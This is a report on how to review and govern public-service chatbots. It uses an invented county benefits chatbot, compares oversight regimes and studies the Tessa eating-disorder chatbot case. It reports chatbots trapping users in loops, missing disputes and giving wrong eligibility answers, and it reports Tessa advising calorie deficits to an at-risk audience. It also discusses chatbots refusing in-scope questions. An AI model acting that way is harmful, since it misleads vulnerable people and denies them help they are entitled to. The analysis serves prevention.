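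One person received a debt collection notice from a company with which they had no account. The chat kept directing them to log in, which they could not do. Its designers had apparently assumed that everyone with a problem would be a customer. A customer with a credit card payment due that day got similarly circular responses and expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Neither person reported a false statement by the chatbot, so an accuracy test could miss both failures.

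The agency also warned that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words, and may just repeat the information the customer is disputing. This could easily happen in a benefits office. A resident who writes, "I sent in my hours and you stopped my benefits anyway", is contesting a decision. If the chatbot responds with a correct explanation of the work rules, it has not addressed the dispute, and the resident may lose time to appeal.

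Banks have a financial reason to tolerate some of this. The report cites an estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per interaction compared with human agents. The bank keeps the saving, while customers lose time and pay late fees. Competition may not correct this, because people usually learn how bad a bank's service is only after choosing it. They can't choose their mortgage servicer or credit reporting company at all, and SNAP applicants can't choose their benefits office.

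The complaints show how chatbots fail but not how often, because people rarely write to a regulator about a chatbot that worked. The agency also did not verify each story. Most of the industry still used at least some simple rule-based chatbots. A newer chatbot might understand the customer with no account but still be unable to help.

The CFPB has since changed its approach. In August 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches New Effort to Crack Down on Everyday Headaches* (2024) announced that the agency would start work on a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing a single button. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to ‘crack down’ on bank chatbots* (2024) reported that the agency also planned rules or guidance on chatbots. Under the Trump administration, the agency withdrew 67 policy statements, interpretive rules and other guidance documents in a Federal Register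 notice (2025), and said it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require.

The chatbot report is not on that list. It never imposed any obligations, as one of its endnotes explains, and the laws behind it still apply. The Regulatory Review's *What Does the CFPB’s Mass Guidance Withdrawal Mean?* (2025) argues that the withdrawal had essentially no legal significance, because courts look for the best reading of a law and not the agency's view of it. That may be right about the law, but a bank deciding how many people to employ to answer its phones will also consider how likely a regulator is to act.

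On 14 August 2026 the CFPB also stopped publishing customers' written complaints in its public database. It still collects them and has moved the old ones to its freedom-of-information reading room. The agency explained that the stories were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative. This is a good reason not to calculate failure rates from them, but a weaker reason to stop publishing them, since a single detailed complaint can reveal a fault nobody had thought to test for. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes using them repeatedly to find larger problems. Reviewers who want recent examples will now have to rely more on their own organisation's complaints.

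From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

### Official answers, given thousands of times

A government's name on a chatbot's page suggests that someone has checked the answers, but they can still be badly wrong, as those from New York City's MyCity chatbot were about employers' and landlords' legal duties. A friendly, conversational style can increase people's trust in the answers. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that chatbots designed to seem like advisers encourage people to rely on them as they would on a doctor or lawyer, but do not owe users the same loyalty. Erickson wants the companies behind these chatbots to have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the user's interests first.

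Erickson argues for the proposal without testing it in an experiment, and it mainly addresses conflicts of interest. It would fit the case of a bank whose chatbot promotes expensive loans. It would help the retired man less because, as Erickson accepts, even a fiduciary can make an honest mistake. Still, the argument gives the county a reason not to make its chatbot seem more like a personal caseworker than it is.

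Trusting a service becomes more dangerous when it gives everyone the same wrong answer. If, as before, 3,000 conversations a month concern SNAP's time limit and a tenth of those come from people aged 55 to 64, a chatbot that still gives 54 as the upper age would mislead 300 people a month. If 30 caseworkers shared the same enquiries equally and one had the age wrong, that caseworker would mislead about 10. A resident who asks human staff twice also has a good chance of getting a different answer and realising that something is wrong.

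Those 300 wrong answers are only 0.5% of the 60,000 conversations, so a low overall error rate could easily hide them. But the county can correct the chatbot for everyone by fixing one document, which is much easier than finding out which of 30 caseworkers has the rule wrong.

A shared supplier can spread a mistake further. If several landlords in a town use the same leasing chatbot with the same settings, a renter turned away by one may get the same reply from the next. So PERQ's promise about all its clients may matter more than Harbor Group's promise about its own flats.

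### Estimating the harm

The county can roughly estimate how many people its chatbot would harm. All the figures here are assumptions. Of the 60,000 conversations a month, 40%, or 24,000, concern eligibility or deadlines. In 5% of those, or 1,200, the chatbot gives a materially wrong answer, meaning that the correct answer would call for a different action. Of the people who receive these answers, 30%, or 360, act without checking. A third of them lose a payment or receive it late, which makes 120 people a month, or 1,440 a year.

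The calculation multiplies the figures together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The most important assumption is therefore the one that could be off by the largest factor. The table shows the result of changing one figure at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Plausible range | People harmed a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about eligibility or deadlines | 40% | 25–60% | 75–180 |
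| Materially wrong answers | 5% | 2–33% | 48–792 |
| People who act without checking | 30% | 10–90% | 40–360 |
| Those who then lose or delay a payment | One third | One sixth to two thirds | 60–240 |

The error rate matters most. Its range runs from the best result Do Rosario and colleagues found for commercial products to the worst rate *SoK* cites for legal research tools. Neither figure comes from benefits questions, so the county would have to measure its own chatbot's error rate. The other ranges are guesses.

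The share of people who act without checking has the next widest range and is harder to measure, because people behave differently when they know someone is testing them. It may also rise as the chatbot improves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised this worry in his 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, which the CFPB report quotes. If the county halved the error rate to 2.5% but users came to trust the chatbot so much that 60% acted without checking, the total would still be 120.

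Using averages can also make the estimated total too low. Suppose that 400 of the 1,200 wrong answers go to people with complicated cases or limited English. Of these people, 60% act without checking, and half of those who act lose or delay a payment. For the other 800, the figures are 15% and a quarter. The averages across all 1,200 people are still 30% and a third, which would give an estimate of 120 lost or delayed payments. The actual total is 150, and 120 of those are in the smaller group.

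The calculation counts a payment that arrives a week late and the loss of a family's health coverage as one person each. It omits spouses and children, people who gave up after repeated exchanges without getting an answer, and people whom the chatbot wrongly encouraged and who may later have to repay money. The woman who never applied belongs in the total, but an office that estimated the final third from its own payment records would miss her. Some people will have several conversations, which could make the total too high.

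### What waiting costs

The estimate also leaves out what happens to residents without the chatbot. The telephone line may have a long queue, and the office may close before people finish work, so some will give up. Eligible people who abandon a call and never apply are as hard to trace as those a chatbot discouraged, and a fair comparison would count both groups. The SNAP experiment is evidence in the chatbot's favour, because correct information led some people to enrol who would otherwise have gone without benefits.

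Suppose that without the chatbot, 10% of the people behind those 24,000 conversations would give up, and that a tenth of those would lose a payment or receive it late. That is 240 people a month, twice as many as with the chatbot. If the county postponed the launch for three months, an extra 360 people would be harmed. If the county used the time to halve the chatbot's error rate, it would then prevent 60 cases a month and make up for the delay after six months. The delay might well be worthwhile for a service that will run for years, unless the county could make the same improvement with the chatbot already in use.

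But if only 3% would give up, the number harmed without the chatbot falls to 72 a month. The chatbot would then make things worse until its error rate fell below 3%. So before anyone argues that residents can't wait, the county should find out how many callers hang up and, if possible, what happens to them afterwards.

Reviewers should also consider how the county would use the savings. At the banking estimate of $0.70 saved per interaction, 60,000 conversations a month would save $42,000, enough to pay several caseworkers. If the county spent that money on its telephone line, people the chatbot could not help would reach a person sooner. If it cut the call centre instead, more callers would give up, including some calling to check what the chatbot had told them.

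## Who reviews the chatbot and what they can decide

The invented county's estimate that its chatbot would harm 120 people a month is of little use unless someone has the authority to act on it. The team building the chatbot knows it best but also has a launch date to meet. The county therefore needs to decide early who starts a review, which documents the team must submit, who reads them, what the readers can order and who may overrule them. Microsoft, the Canadian and US governments, the European Union and Stanford University have all answered these questions, and they differ most on how easily a reviewer can stop a project.

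### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses process

At Microsoft the project's own staff, or the salespeople dealing with a customer, start the review. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), they must report a system if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of three things:

- have a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
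- restrict or undermine human rights

An internal advisory committee called Aether first proposed such criteria in 2017, as Horvitz (2018), Microsoft's chief scientific officer, recounts. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page that describes an older version of the committee structure, gives the route a case follows:

1. An employee submits the case through a central tool.
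2. A "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague trained to liaise with the central team, gathers the facts and looks for guidance from similar cases.
3. If earlier guidance doesn't settle the matter, the champ presents it to a working group of experts.
4. The working group can pass it up to the full Aether Committee, which advises the company's senior leaders. They decide novel, high-impact cases.

The training page describes one request that took this route. A law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons and identify prisoners as they moved around inside. The working group decided each use separately. It refused to support the traffic stops because it judged the technology too immature to prevent its mistakes from causing harm, and the customer dropped that part. It allowed a trial inside the prisons on condition that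 people kept control of the system and that the customer trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before going further. The county's reviewers could also decide each use separately, for example by approving answers about the rules and refusing to let the chatbot submit forms.

A permanent Sensitive Uses team now handles the cases. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists engineering, law, social science and public policy among the team's backgrounds, and a separate panel adds expertise in human rights, privacy and security. The reviews result in requirements that often go beyond the company's general standard. One case was Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. It runs only when the radiologist calls it up, and the radiologist must sign off on a draft before it can enter a patient's record.

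The team received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 1,900 since 2019. Nearly 30% of the past year's cases involved systems made for particular customers, about a fifth of them in healthcare and life sciences. Microsoft breaks the cases down by technology and type of customer but not by outcome, so the figures don't show how often the team refuses a project or changes one.

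The reviewers all work for the company that wants to sell the product, which is an obvious weakness. But they see the product early enough to change its design, while an outside panel that saw only the finished product might only be able to add a warning label. When the reviewers assessed Copilot Health, a health chatbot, they and the product team worried that it would answer without enough information. For example, a user who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. The product team therefore designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions.

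### Canada's scored questionnaire

In Canada, a score determines how much review a federal system gets. The score comes from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final result.

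The answers about risk can add up to 169 points, including up to 55 for questions about data and up to 52 for questions about effects on people. The total, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. A department can also earn up to 77 points for mitigation, and it deducts 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of them.

Suppose that an invented system scores 88 points for risk, or 52%, which is Level III. With 61 points for mitigation (79%) it stays there. With 62 (81%), its risk score falls to 74.8, or 44%, and it drops to Level II. A single point on the form can therefore change what the department has to do. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025, set these duties among others:

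| Level | Outside experts | Final decision on a person's case | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Software may make it | No special approval |
| II | At least one | Software may make it | No special approval |
| III | At least one | A person must make it | Head of the department |
| IV | At least two | A person must make it | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A score prevents a manager from simply declaring a project harmless. But the department scores itself, and it is instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know an answer. That is cautious for questions about mitigation, but for questions about risk it makes a system look safer the less the department has found out about it.

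A chatbot that explains rules without using personal data would probably avoid many of the 55 points tied to data, even if it badly misled people. The questionnaire might not even be required, because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats chatbots that direct clients to government websites as outside the rules.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a machine-learning model for employment insurance at Level I, with a score of 30 points, so it needed no outside expert and no notice to the public. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* from PSPC, the federal procurement department, puts an AI assistant that helps clear a backlog of pay cases at Level II.

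At Level II and above, outside experts check the department's work. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* generally expects reviewers to have at least five years' relevant experience and recommends choosing them from outside the department. It also warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems, since each would have a reason to be lenient. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers begin by checking the questionnaire, and if they find discrepancies, they should pause until the department has addressed them. They also examine evidence on data quality, fairness, privacy, security and similar matters, but they needn't repeat the department's tests.

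The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. However, the department chooses the reviewers, usually pays them and can reject their recommendations. Their report goes to the senior official responsible for the programme that would use the system. That official must consider the report, but at Level II can go ahead without anyone else's approval.

### Rules for US agencies and EU service owners

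For high-impact AI, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires seven minimum practices in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- continuing monitoring
- training for the staff who operate the system
- human oversight
- remedies or appeals for people it affects
- consultation with users and the public

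According to a summary by FairNow, a company that sells AI compliance software, the impact assessment must cover the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its likely effects, its costs and a schedule for reassessment. It must also include the results of an independent review. The reviewer can work for the same agency but must not have been directly involved in developing the system.

An agency needs a plan for discontinuing a system that does not perform properly. But its chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices by finding in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The second ground is fairly broad, since an agency with a long queue could say that almost any delay impedes its operations. The main check on waivers is publicity. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal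 Agencies* explains that agencies must track their waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These organizations must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, who it is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do to those people. They must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the organization will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

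The service owner sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises such systems, on a standard template and doesn't have to wait for a reply. Public bodies also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. The service owner writes the assessment itself. The Act's preamble encourages it to involve affected groups and independent experts where appropriate, but Article 27 doesn't require this. The service owner can also reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the supplier, though a supplier's assessment is unlikely to cover local details such as the opening hours of a particular county's telephone line.

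### Stanford's hold on research money

Researchers who apply to participating grant programmes at Stanford receive no money until they complete the university's Ethics and Society Review, which covers research proposals rather than public services. They write a short statement of the risks their work poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from different fields reads the statement and may ask for changes.

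*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals to an AI grant programme. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to include the people affected, dual use (others using the work for harm) and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%. The responses were also self-reported, and researchers who depend on a grant programme have some reason not to criticise it.

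The five procedures compare as follows.

| | Independence | Timing | Publicity | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Company staff | Before release | Totals and selected cases | Yes, with senior leaders deciding the hardest cases |
| Canada | Outside experts from Level II, whom the department chooses | Questionnaire at design and before launch, experts before launch | Assessment and expert review, or a summary | Officials or ministers decide, and experts only advise |
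| M-25-21 | A reviewer who did not help develop the system | Before deployment | Waivers | Yes, unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver |
| Article 27 | None required | Before first use | Summary, for public bodies | None in the assessment itself |
| Stanford | Academics from several fields | Before funding | Overall results | Yes, by holding back the grant |

Canada's process is the most public, but Stanford's has the most useful way of stopping a project. Under Article 27, a project goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, and intervening late takes courage. At Stanford, a project can't go ahead until the panel has finished its review, so the researchers have a reason to answer its questions quickly. The county could copy this by requiring the reviewers' approval before it signs the contract and again before it opens the chatbot to the public.

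### What the supplier owes the service owner

The review needs both the supplier, who knows how the chatbot works and how it performed in tests, and the service owner, who knows the residents, the local rules and what happens when someone misses a deadline. A supplier's standard terms usually leave a good deal of responsibility with the customer. Microsoft, for example, tells customers who use its finished AI products that they remain responsible for training users, setting usage policies, complying with the law and making sure that people review the outputs and use them appropriately.

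Microsoft is stricter when it is the customer. In 2026 it added a chapter to its internal standard on deploying other companies' AI applications. Its teams must study the developer's account of the product's intended uses and limitations, assess the risks of their own use, record the remaining risks and the reasons for going ahead, and write an incident plan. A county has less bargaining power than Microsoft, but it can ask for the same information. It should ask before signing, while the supplier still wants the sale, and write four things into the contract.

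The first is test results for the version the county is buying, including the questions, the grading rules and the wrong answers. The county also needs permission to run its own tests and publish what it finds.

The county needs notice of model changes because the supplier may switch to a cheaper model, or the company behind the model may retire it. The chatbot's page would look the same afterward, but the county would have tested a different model. The contract should require, say, 30 days' notice and let the county rerun its tests and refuse the change. If the old model is no longer available, the county should be able to leave the contract without penalty.

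Logs should record the question, the answer, the passages the system retrieved, the model version and the time. With only the question and answer, the county could see that the chatbot misled the retired man about the time limit but not whether the search missed the right passage or the model misread it. (How long to keep such records is a question of privacy as well as evidence.)

The right to audit is the hardest to obtain. Canada's 2023 directive offers a model clause, which required a department using proprietary software to obtain every released version, keep the right to test the software for an audit or investigation, and be able to authorise outsiders to examine it. But a small supplier that rents its language model from a larger company can't hand that model over. Under M-25-21, agencies that cannot see inside a system can instead query it and observe the outputs, or give the vendor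 test data and obtain the results. Querying the system is better, because the county then controls the test conditions. The contract should still give the county access to the supplier's own records of faults and complaints.

### Whether reviews change anything

The main objection to ethical review is that it becomes paperwork. The team fills in a form, someone signs it, and the chatbot launches unchanged, but later and officially declared safe. That could be worse than no review, because a completed assessment discourages further questions.

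New York City provides some support for this view. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish an independent audit for race and gender bias. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The law leaves employers considerable discretion over whether it covers their software, so an outsider can't tell an employer who is exempt from one who is ignoring it. The study shows how little a duty to publish can achieve if the organisation under review decides whether the duty applies. It doesn't show that audits are useless where they take place.

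The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official sign a report confirming compliance before a system is launched, and that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and occasions when staff overrode the system. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the June 2025 amendments to the directive strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing and monitoring.

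The Stanford survey and Microsoft's accounts of its own cases provide evidence on the other side. Microsoft's refusal to support facial recognition at traffic stops is the clearest example of a review that changed a project, though the company chose which cases to publish. None of this evidence compares similar services with and without a review, so nobody can say how much harm reviews prevent. In the examples where reviews led to real change, the reviewers arrived before the design or funding was final and could withhold something the project needed. Those two conditions are a reasonable basis for the county's procedure, even if the evidence is thin.

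Four faults would make the county's review a formality, and it can guard against each of them.

**The review comes after the purchase.** Suppose the county signs a three-year contract for $500,000 and only then asks for a review. If the reviewers refuse, the county will have to explain the wasted money to the public, so the reviewers will be under pressure to approve the chatbot with conditions. Starting the review at the design stage, as Canada does with its questionnaire, avoids this. It also partly addresses the worry about residents who can't wait, because the reviewers can work while the team builds.

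**The review panel shouldn't answer to the project's sponsor.** If the head of the benefits office promised the chatbot to the county board, that person shouldn't appoint the reviewers or write their performance appraisals. The panel could report to the county's chief executive instead. It should be able to approve the chatbot, approve it for some tasks only, demand changes or reject it. The chief executive could overrule the panel, but only by giving written reasons that the county publishes.

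A team can fill in the review forms without testing anything. It can truthfully write that it has "a process for ensuring accuracy" without knowing how often the chatbot is wrong. For every claim about performance, the reviewers should ask for the result, the date and the version tested. They should also spend an afternoon asking the chatbot their own questions. If the team doesn't know something about a risk, the reviewers should assume the worst plausible answer until the team finds out, which is the opposite of the Canadian instruction.

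The people affected by the chatbot are absent from the review. Canada recommends consulting them where possible, and the Stanford panel often found them missing from research plans. A caseworker would know which letters residents misunderstand, and someone who has lived on SNAP would know what a month without it is like. The county should have at least two residents with experience of benefits on the panel, since eight officials could easily ignore one. It should pay these residents for their time and give them the same vote as everyone else.

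### The papers the county's reviewers should demand

The reviewers should refuse to begin their final review until they have these documents:

- **A list of tasks**, including those the chatbot must not attempt, with the answers to the five questions about what people stand to lose.
- **The estimate of harm**, showing which figures the team measured and which it guessed, along with the number of callers who now give up on the telephone line.
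- **A description of the system** that names the supplier, the model and its version, and shows what the chatbot can read or change.
- **An inventory of the approved documents**, with the date of each and the name of the person who must update it when the law changes.
- **Test results** from both the supplier and the county, with every serious wrong answer in full.
- **The draft contract**, with the clauses on tests, model changes, logs and audits marked, and the usage policy of the company that provides the model.
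- **Legal advice** on which laws apply, and whether the approved answers are themselves lawful.
- **The privacy and security assessments**, with a list of the problems still open.
- **A record of consultation** that names the groups the team met, what they objected to and what the team changed as a result.
- **The staffing plan for hand-overs**, with opening hours and the number of conversations that caseworkers can realistically take.
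- **The plan for monitoring and incidents**, including the name of the person who can switch the chatbot off on a Sunday.
- **A statement of the remaining risks**, signed by the official who accepts them, with any reviewer's dissent attached.

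## Setting the chatbot's purpose, limits and manner

When the invented county's reviewers ask for a list of tasks, they assume that the county needs a chatbot. Clearer web pages, a guided form or more caseworkers might serve residents better, and the reviewers should compare these options with a chatbot before they discuss what it may say.

### Whether a chatbot is the right remedy

Clearer pages work best for common questions that have the same answer for everyone. Staff can check a page before they publish it, and there is no risk of hallucination. The county would need good pages even with a chatbot, because retrieval-augmented generation takes its answers from them. In *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), the UK's Government Digital Service warned other departments that its guidance chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, can "only be as good as the content" they publish. For example, if USDA's guidance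 covered SNAP's two work rules in one paragraph, it would help readers, and the chatbot's search would be less likely to find only one of the rules.

A guided form asks fixed questions and applies fixed rules to the replies. It suits decisions that depend on a few definite facts. Suppose a form for SNAP's time limit asked residents to choose one of three age bands and answer five yes-or-no questions, such as whether they receive disability benefits. That makes 96 possible combinations (3 × 2⁵), and staff could check every one before launch. A form's weakness is that residents have to know it exists and recognise that it is the one they need.

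Caseworkers are the right people to handle disputes, judgement calls and anything that requires opening a file. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some people in its pilots wanted an adviser with access to their personal information, which the chatbot couldn't offer. But caseworkers are expensive to hire and aren't available at night.

A chatbot is most useful when people can't name the rule they need, or when the answer is scattered over several pages. The Government Digital Service gives the example of a new parent who asks what help is available, a question that involves guidance from three departments. Of the app users who answered its survey, 73% found the chatbot useful, but the team analysed only 45 responses, so the true figure could plausibly be from 59% to 84%. Nobody compared the chatbot with a better set of pages.

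The county can make that comparison by reading 400 recent enquiries and deciding which remedy would have worked for each. Suppose that 140 people had missed an answer that was already on the website, 80 had questions a short form could settle, 120 were asking about their own case and 60 had problems that involved several programmes. The chatbot is clearly the best remedy only for the last 60. It might also help the first 140, but rewriting the pages would help them too, with less risk. On these figures, the county should rewrite the pages and build the form first.

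### Topics, sources and refusals

If the county still wants the chatbot, it needs a written scope that a tester can check replies against. "Questions about benefits" is too vague for that. Both the county and the scope below are invented.

| What the resident asks | What the chatbot does | What it leaves to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| How a rule works | Explains it from approved documents, with the exceptions | Nothing, unless the documents are silent |
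| Whether the rule applies to them | States the rule and the facts it depends on, then links to the form | The conclusion |
| What is happening with their case | Gives the telephone number and opening hours | The answer, which needs a caseworker |
| Whether to appeal | Explains the deadline and how to file | Advice on the merits, which needs a lawyer |
| Whether an illness exempts them from work | Explains what evidence the office accepts | The medical judgement |

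The second row is the hardest case because the retired man may misapply the rule if the chatbot only recites it, but applying it for him would be personal advice. The form is a reasonable compromise because staff have checked every result it can give. The scope should also require the chatbot to mention the time limit whenever it mentions the exemption for people over 60.

GOV.UK Chat draws only on published guidance and declines questions outside that scope. In the first pilot, it also failed to answer some in-scope questions because people had phrased them ambiguously. The team then let it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of in-scope questions and declines the rest. If the county's chatbot declined at the same rate and received one in-scope question in each of its 60,000 monthly conversations, it would decline 7,200 of them a month, so its refusals should be worded as carefully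 as its answers.

The main danger is that a resident reads "I can't help with that" as "you can't have that". A refusal should therefore make clear that the limit is the chatbot's and is unrelated to the resident's eligibility, and it should give a next step the resident can take at that hour. For example, the chatbot could say, "I can't see your case, so I don't know why your payment stopped. You may still be able to appeal. The deadline is on your letter, and caseworkers answer this number from 8 am."

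A scope can be too narrow as well. People who get three refusals in a row may take their question to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no list of approved documents and, by the Government Digital Service's measurements, answers government questions less accurately. The reviewers should ask why each topic is prohibited and remove any prohibition that serves only to spare the county embarrassment.

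### Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) lost control of a chatbot that had a narrow, well-tested purpose. In 2018 NEDA began funding researchers to build the chatbot, Tessa, which delivered a course on body image to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. The company X2AI, now called Cass, ran the software. People wrote Tessa's replies in advance.

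Scripted replies can still be harmful. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) covers 2,409 people who used an early version of the chatbot Tessa. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one replied that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Following its script, Tessa responded that it was "awesome" that she could recognise such a moment. The researchers had written praise to encourage users to continue, but had not foreseen that it might follow an answer like this.

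They found these replies by reading the transcripts. Seven of them shared the work, each spending up to two hours a month, for a total of no more than 60 hours over six months. They replaced most of the praise with neutral statements. They also used software to classify each comment as positive, negative or unsure, and used the result to choose between prewritten replies. After March 2020 they read another 26,305 lines of users' comments and found only a few minor errors.

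*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that this software meant Tessa was never truly rule-based, and cites the inappropriate replies as evidence. That seems to get the cause wrong, because the bad replies that Chan and colleagues describe were fixed sentences, and the classifier was part of the remedy. But the article is right that being "rule-based" doesn't guarantee that a chatbot is safe.

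The revised course did some good compared with waiting. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial in which 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder received either Tessa or a place on a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen about a fifth of a standard deviation further in the Tessa group, a small effect. The odds of staying free of an eating disorder were roughly twice as high in that group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59 times). Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. The trial did not compare Tessa with a person or enrol people who were already ill.

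NEDA also ran a helpline, which nearly 70,000 people used in 2022. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, many callers were suicidal, and the volunteers had no crisis training. Staff could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days. In a call on 31 March 2023, four days after the staff formally notified NEDA of their union, managers told them that the helpline would close. NEDA's leaders denied that the closure was connected to the union. The board's chair spoke on the call of a "transition to Tessa", but the chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate and that NEDA had never meant Tessa to offer the same human connection.

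By then Tessa was no longer the chatbot the researchers had tested, because Cass had added a question-and-answer feature in 2022 that used generative AI to write new replies. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says that NEDA's contract included the change, while Thompson says that nobody told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused. In a statement to Cheddar, in *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, NEDA describes an arrangement with "zero opportunity for generative programming".

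One warning had come in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorders charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. The text was quickly removed, but Rauws and the researchers still disagree about who wrote it. Rauws also recalls a complaint in early 2023 about the generative feature itself, but Thompson could not identify that complaint.

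In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) chatbot. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA, which had already closed its helpline, withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots of the conversation.

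Tessa gave fairly ordinary dieting advice, so a fact-checker might have passed it. The advice was dangerous because of who was likely to be asking, so a scope for the chatbot should have prohibited weight-loss advice, however accurate.

A review of purpose would have started with the people who used the helpline. Tessa's course was for women who were not yet ill. In the study by Chan and colleagues, the researchers turned away people who screened positive for an eating disorder and told them how to reach NEDA's helpline, so the chatbot's design depended on the service it came to replace. Reviewers who read the study would have asked where people who screened positive would go after June, and whether NEDA could reduce the helpline's load another way. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer, suggested keeping both the helpline and the chatbot, which would send people in crisis to a crisis line.

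A review of changes would have examined what the 2022 upgrade did. If Rauws is right about the contract, NEDA agreed to something its leaders did not understand, and if Thompson is right, the supplier changed the product without permission. Either way, someone at NEDA could have found the problem by typing a few questions about weight into the new version. The model-change clause in the county's contract should therefore also cover new features, particularly any that let the software write its own replies.

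### Work reserved for licensed professionals

The *Science & Tech Spotlight* on chatbots and mental health, published on 20 November 2026 by Congress's audit office, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Two companies advertise that their chatbots have an FDA designation that allows faster review, but the designation does not guarantee approval. The GAO also reports experts' concern that companies may lead people to expect care comparable to a professional's by describing their chatbots as using therapeutic approaches.

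Illinois went further and banned AI therapy. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions. They must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

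*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Colorado's ban took effect on 12 August 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). The laws described as bans vary. *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes Tennessee's as barring chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Utah, by contrast, permits mental health chatbots that disclose what they are and protect users' data.

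California nearly joined the seven when its legislature passed SB 903, which would have prohibited companies from offering therapy through a companion chatbot, but the governor vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has prohibited AI systems from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed person.

The shortage of therapists is the best argument against a ban. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, written in support of SB 903, concedes that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Many of these people would get no help without a chatbot, and the trial of Tessa suggests that an automated course can be better than no help. But Tessa's course was scripted, and researchers had corrected it line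 by line, so the trial is weak evidence about chatbots that write their own replies.

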